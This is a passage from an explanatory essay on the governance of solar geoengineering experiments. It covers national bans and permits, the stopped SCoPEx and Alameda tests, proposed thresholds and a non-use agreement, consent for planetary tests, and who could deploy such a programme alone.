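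Governments have tried to agree on something more specific. Lazard reports that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither. Switzerland led both attempts, in 2019 and 2024. The 2024 resolution asked only for a group of experts to study the subject, and failed partly because African and Latin American governments wanted stronger language against using the technology.

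### Bans and permits

There is little national law on such tests either. Mexico's government announced in 2023 that it intended to ban solar geoengineering after Make Sunsets launched balloons there without asking permission. The company moved to the United States, where Poulin found that it was still launching balloons in February 2026.

American federal law mainly requires people who modify the weather to report it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration collects the reports but cannot refuse permission or impose conditions. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, cite an official audit's estimate that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. They conclude that no federal agency has clear authority over solar geoengineering.

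State legislators have tried to fill the gap with bans. Hester and Segall count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, aimed at solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Three states have enacted bans: Tennessee in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the 2026 sessions, but only one became law, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). Some of the support for bans comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind airliners contain chemicals sprayed in secret. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), which amends the state's ban, mentions "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine".

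Violating Florida's ban is a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. Like Louisiana's, the ban covers releases made for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. A researcher could argue that releasing a kilogram of sulphate to study droplets has no such purpose, but few universities would risk prosecution to test that argument. Hester and Segall warn that some bills are broad enough to cover a scientist running a climate model, but Louisiana's text applies only to putting something into the air.

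| Rule | One-kilogram release | Climate-response test |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 biodiversity decision | probably outside it | governments should prevent it, but the decision does not bind them |
| London Protocol amendment | not in force, and concerns the sea | the same |
| ENMOD | allowed if peaceful | allowed if peaceful |
| General duty to prevent harm abroad | little relevance | assess, notify and take care |
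| Florida and Louisiana bans | possibly a crime | a crime, but only within the state |

The strictest laws therefore restrict small experiments most effectively. Someone planning a planetary test could fly from another state or over the open ocean.

Hester and Segall propose permits instead, arguing that a ban leaves a state unable to demand monitoring and disclosure from the people it most needs to watch. Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, with just under 60,000 people, passed a permit law on 20 October 2026 after a cloud-seeding company surprised the town of Homer with tests. Anyone planning to modify the weather or climate there must now disclose the plan and obtain permission or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), also by Segall, calls this the leading global model but says the law could use a more explicit standard for deciding who gets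 a permit. The law is a sensible way to prevent surprise tests, but neither a borough nor a state such as Florida has the authority to decide whether someone may change the Indian monsoon.

### Two experiments that stopped

Harvard researchers first proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in 2014. A balloon with propellers would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, about 20 km up. It would then have flown back through the roughly kilometre-long plume to measure the particles and any changes in air chemistry.

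Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019 that included Talati. In 2021 the team planned a first flight from northern Sweden, in the homeland of the Indigenous Saami people. The flight would have tested only the balloon and its equipment, releasing nothing. The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in several countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that Harvard stop. They objected that nobody had consulted the Saami, that the committee was almost entirely American, and that the project was a step towards a technology with potentially catastrophic risks. The committee recommended waiting until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the researchers called off the flight. They considered moving to the United States but ended the project in March 2024.

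The second experiment began a few weeks later. A team from the University of Washington, supported by SilverLining, sprayed sea salt from the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier moored at Alameda, California. The team planned to release less than 100 tons a year to study how the particles spread and how well the sprayer worked over water. The experiment tested equipment and did not attempt to brighten clouds.

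The organisers of the Alameda salt-spray test had checked that they were complying with the law, but had not set up any public process beforehand. The city council learned of the test from the *New York Times*. The city told the team to stop in May, and in June the council voted unanimously not to let it resume, although independent studies had found no harm to health or the environment. E&E News later obtained records showing that the researchers had also been planning a much larger trial, over an area of ocean bigger than Puerto Rico. Those records made it look reasonable for residents to suspect that the salt spray was a first step.

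| | SCoPEx | Alameda |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release | a few kilograms of calcium carbonate | less than 100 tons of sea salt a year |
| What was released | nothing | some of the salt |
| Oversight | independent committee, set up five years in | legal checks only |
| Who objected | Saami Council and environmental groups | city officials and residents |
| Who ended it | the researchers, after the committee's advice | the city council |

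Talati blames Alameda's failure on secrecy and thinks Harvard's committee came too late. Supporters of research might instead conclude that openness gives opponents time to organise. Talati worries that some scientists are already concluding this, and that work will move to companies or armed forces. The Swedish case could also be seen as successful oversight, since the committee found that the team lacked local support and the flight did not happen.

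In both places the objectors had power because the researchers needed a site: a launch site for the balloon and a mooring for the *Hornet*. A climate-response test would need airfields, so the countries that hosted them could refuse. But a farmer in India who depends on the monsoon would have no such power, because he controls no site that the researchers need.

### Principles, thresholds and a ban

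In 2009 a group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles, the best-known attempt to guide research. They are:

1. Governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good.
2. The public should take part in decisions.
3. Researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results.
4. Independent bodies should assess the effects.
5. Governance should be in place before deployment.

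Under the second principle, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent. Because of the word "ideally", an organiser who finds consent impossible to obtain can still claim to have followed the principles. Harvard's team satisfied much of the third and fourth principles but fell short on the second. The principles do not define "deployment", so it is unclear whether a ten-year climate-response test would require governance first.

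In *Science* in 2013, Parson and Keith proposed that governments allow experiments below a global annual average of about 10⁻⁶ W/m² and declare a moratorium on anything above 10⁻² W/m². If each tonne of sulphur dioxide cools the planet as much as Keith, Duren and MacMartin assumed, the lower limit corresponds to about 4 tonnes a year and the upper one to about 40,000.

The annual average forcing of an experiment is

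local forcing × (area affected ÷ area of the Earth) × (duration in years)

A balloon that produces 0.1 W/m² over 10 km² for four weeks creates a global annual average of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ W/m², several thousand times below the lower limit.

| Experiment described earlier | Forcing averaged over the globe and a year | Under the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon release of under 1 kg of sulphur | about 10⁻¹⁰ W/m² | allowed |
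| 500-tonne scaling test | 2 × 10⁻⁴ W/m² | in between |
| Brightening 40,000 km² of cloud for four weeks | 3–6 × 10⁻⁴ W/m² | in between |
| 25,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide over a season | about 6 × 10⁻³ W/m² | in between, just under the upper limit |
| Climate-response test | 0.5 W/m² | barred |

The thresholds would settle the easy cases without requiring anyone to judge an organiser's motives. Their obvious weakness is that global averages hide local effects. The cloud experiment would have a modest effect globally, but it would change the sunlight beneath the clouds by 50 to 100 W/m², enough to matter to anything living there. A government could also evade a limit by splitting a large release into many small ones, unless the limit applied to their total. Hamilton's objection that physical effects are not the only risks is strongest for the smallest experiments. The Saami Council opposed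 SCoPEx even though it would have been far below the lower threshold.

The two limits differ by four orders of magnitude, and most of the next generation of experiments would fall between them. Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues tried to sort these cases in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (2026). According to a summary by Geoengineering News, they replace the division into small and large with near-, intermediate- and distant-phase experiments, each with different scientific aims, scales and needs for oversight. They also identify grey areas in European Union law. A companion review of past experiments, by some of the same researchers, considers technical feasibility, whether observers can monitor an experiment, whether its effects are reversible and whether it has "exit ramps". These questions are useful in the middle range, where a single number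 is not enough to judge an experiment, but sorting experiments does not give anyone the authority to approve them.

The International Non-Use Agreement, which a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed in 2022, would commit governments not to fund the development of solar geoengineering, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on the technology, deploy it, or support its acceptance in international institutions. Ordinary climate research could continue. African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023.

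One of the campaign's main arguments is that the present international system cannot give all countries fair control over a technology that affects everyone, so nobody could legitimately decide to use it. If so, preparing it for use is pointless at best. This is a good argument against a climate-response test, but it is less convincing against a balloon carrying a kilogram of material, which affects nobody's climate, unless one also believes that small experiments lead to large ones. Poulin notes that other researchers have objected to the campaign and called for a more inclusive approach based on evidence. A non-use agreement would also bind only the countries that joined it, and the ones most likely to act alone have the least reason to join.

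### Whose consent a planetary test would need

In medical research, volunteers normally have to agree before taking part, and they can leave whenever they like. In a planetary test, a right to withdraw would amount to a veto, because the operators could respect one country's withdrawal only by stopping the test for everyone.

Asking eight billion people individually is out of the question, but governments could consent on behalf of their citizens. Even this would be very hard if every government had to agree. There are 193 members of the United Nations. If each had an independent 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them would is

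0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 14%

If each of the 193 UN member states had an independent 95% chance of approving a test, the chance that all of them would approve it would be about one in 20,000. Governments influence one another, so the real odds would differ, but a unanimity rule would probably prevent any test.

Majority voting avoids this problem but creates others. In the UN General Assembly each country has one vote, and the smallest two-thirds of members contain only about 8% of the world's people. If votes were allocated by population, India and China together would have over a third of them. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but only to deal with threats to peace, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The UN climate convention works by consensus, which in practice lets a few determined countries hold up a decision.

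A government's agreement to a test may not be enough even within its own borders. The Saami, for example, live in four countries and are a small minority in each. Under a 2007 UN declaration, governments should consult Indigenous peoples to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them, and a planetary test would affect all these peoples at once.

People who have not been born cannot consent. A trustee could speak for them, as Wales's commissioner for future generations does in a limited way, but nobody knows what risks future people would accept. Philosophers have also found it hard to say how a decision to test could wrong them. A change in the climate alters where people live and when they meet, so after a few generations it would alter who is born. Someone living in 2200 might exist only because of the test, and could then hardly complain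 that it had made them worse off. Derek Parfit, who made this non-identity problem famous, still thought such choices could be wrong. We can think it worse to leave the world in a bad state, whoever lives in it. In any case, many of the people who would live longest with the results of a test are already alive, as children.

Future generations cannot be asked to authorise a test, but one way to respect them is to leave them able to decide for themselves. A ten-year test that ended on schedule would do this much better than a programme that nobody could safely stop. Preserving their ability to decide is also a reason for caution about anything that might drive a species extinct, since they could not reverse it.

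The lack of unanimous consent does not by itself rule out a planetary test. Governments approve power stations, motorways and new chemicals without it, and continued emissions also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Such decisions are usually acceptable because the people affected can vote, protest or go to court, but these protections have no planetary equivalent. A test approved by a large majority of governments, including those most exposed to a failed monsoon, would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one approved by the United States or China alone, though it would still fall well short of consent.

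### Acting without permission

Besides its nuclear tests, the United States has already run one experiment around the whole planet without the world's agreement. In May 1963 it put some 480 million tiny copper needles into orbit to see whether they would reflect radio signals. Astronomers had protested for years that this might spoil their observations. Most of the needles fell back within a few years, pushed down by sunlight as planned. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 now requires governments to consult others before a space experiment that might cause harmful interference, but it does not require them to get permission.

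A country acting alone would find it much harder to cool the planet than to launch needles. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme that would cool the Earth by 1°C by the middle of the century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft flying without interruption, which only ten countries could manage. Only the United States and China could do so against strong international opposition.

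Money alone is a weaker barrier. Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs* reports an estimate of $2–2.5 billion a year over a programme's first fifteen years, which dozens of governments and some individuals could pay. But the aircraft do not exist, and a country under pressure would also need airfields, supplies and a way to protect both. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) describes Wake Smith's plan to cool only the poles. It would require doubling the size of airports such as Stockholm's and Anchorage's and building new ones in Chile and Argentina, for about $15 billion. Smith thought only the largest economies could afford it. The plan would also depend on several host countries, any of which could refuse.

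In November 2026, *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* from Harvard's Salata Institute reported a researcher's similar finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature. This is reassuring about a small state or a billionaire acting alone, but it offers no reassurance about a great power.

The climate-response test would need a much smaller fleet than a full programme, with twenty or more converted airliners. These can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where it begins lower down, so they could not copy a tropical deployment. But more than ten countries could probably assemble such a fleet. Other governments could detect the plumes by satellite, but deciding how to respond would be harder, and a determined government might run the fleet for a season before they could agree.

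Companies and individuals could do far less. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore cooling by large numbers of private groups, perhaps with small balloons. Matching the climate-response test with balloons that each carried a kilogram of sulphur dioxide would take two billion launches a year, or more than five million a day. Make Sunsets has shown that nobody reliably stops small releases, but it has not shown that they could add up to a planetary one.

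Make Sunsets is more important as an example of an attitude. Its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it", since nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change. That complaint is fair, but the same reasoning would let anyone with a different idea of the right temperature act on it. The company sells "cooling credits" and, Chalmin reports, now lets others use its patented method for free.

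Stardust says it wants to sell to governments, so a state would have to approve any large release of its particles. The company could still influence that decision, and Talati reports that it has begun lobbying in Washington. *Delaware Corporate Law as Geoengineering Regulation*, a law article summarised by Geoengineering News, suggests that American company law might become one of the main checks on such firms, because directors have a duty to monitor serious risks. It warns that the same law could encourage opportunism. Directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, who may not be the people whose rainfall a release could affect.

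Governments may be closer to considering solar geoengineering than they admit. Two former officials said in September 2026 that policymakers in the United States and the European Union were weighing it in private (Hiar, 2026, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*).

### Rehearsing the decision

ARIA has also paid for exercises exploring how such a decision might be made. Trish Lavery's *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) sets out four scenarios for 2036, developed with more than 250 policymakers, scientists and members of the public and a separate panel of 22 experts. In these scenarios, an international agreement on restraint comes under pressure, a company prepares a large outdoor test, misinformation disrupts an Arctic research programme, and one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere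 but nobody can verify the claim. In all four, values, living costs, self-defence or rivalry shaped the outcome more than climate science did. The panel also judged that deployment would be defensible only if accompanied by faster emission cuts and a credible way to stop.

ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes a second project, a set of three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other actors. Each player had aims and red lines, and the organisers modelled the setting on present tensions between countries. None of the three groups agreed on how to govern SAI.

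Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the talks. The players representing scientists were often overlooked, especially early on, while false claims circulated freely. Countries that could not produce or check evidence for themselves could not negotiate on equal terms. Some players also exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect domestic experiments. A forcing threshold would remove that ambiguity, which may be why a government that wanted to keep its options open would resist one.

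A role-playing exercise with thirty-five people is weak evidence of what real governments would do. The organisers chose the aims and red lines, and the setting they created was likely to make theрlayers act as rivals. The exercise also lasted only two days, while real treaties take years. But it would be rash to dismiss the result, because actual governments have done no better. They failed twice at the UN Environment Assembly to agree even on studying the subject.

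The simulations did produce some starting points: shared principles for research, better monitoring, and scientific expertise spread across more countries. Governments could agree to these without deciding whether anyone should ever cool the planet, and the monitoring would be as useful to a country that opposed SAI as to one that wanted to use it.

Rival governments have agreed to restrict tests in the atmosphere before. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They could agree partly because each could detect most violations and could keep testing underground. Governments could also detect most violations of a ban on large aerosol tests. Jointly approving such a test would be harder than banning it, because they would also have to agree on how much to cool the planet,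 who would fly the aircraft and when to stop.
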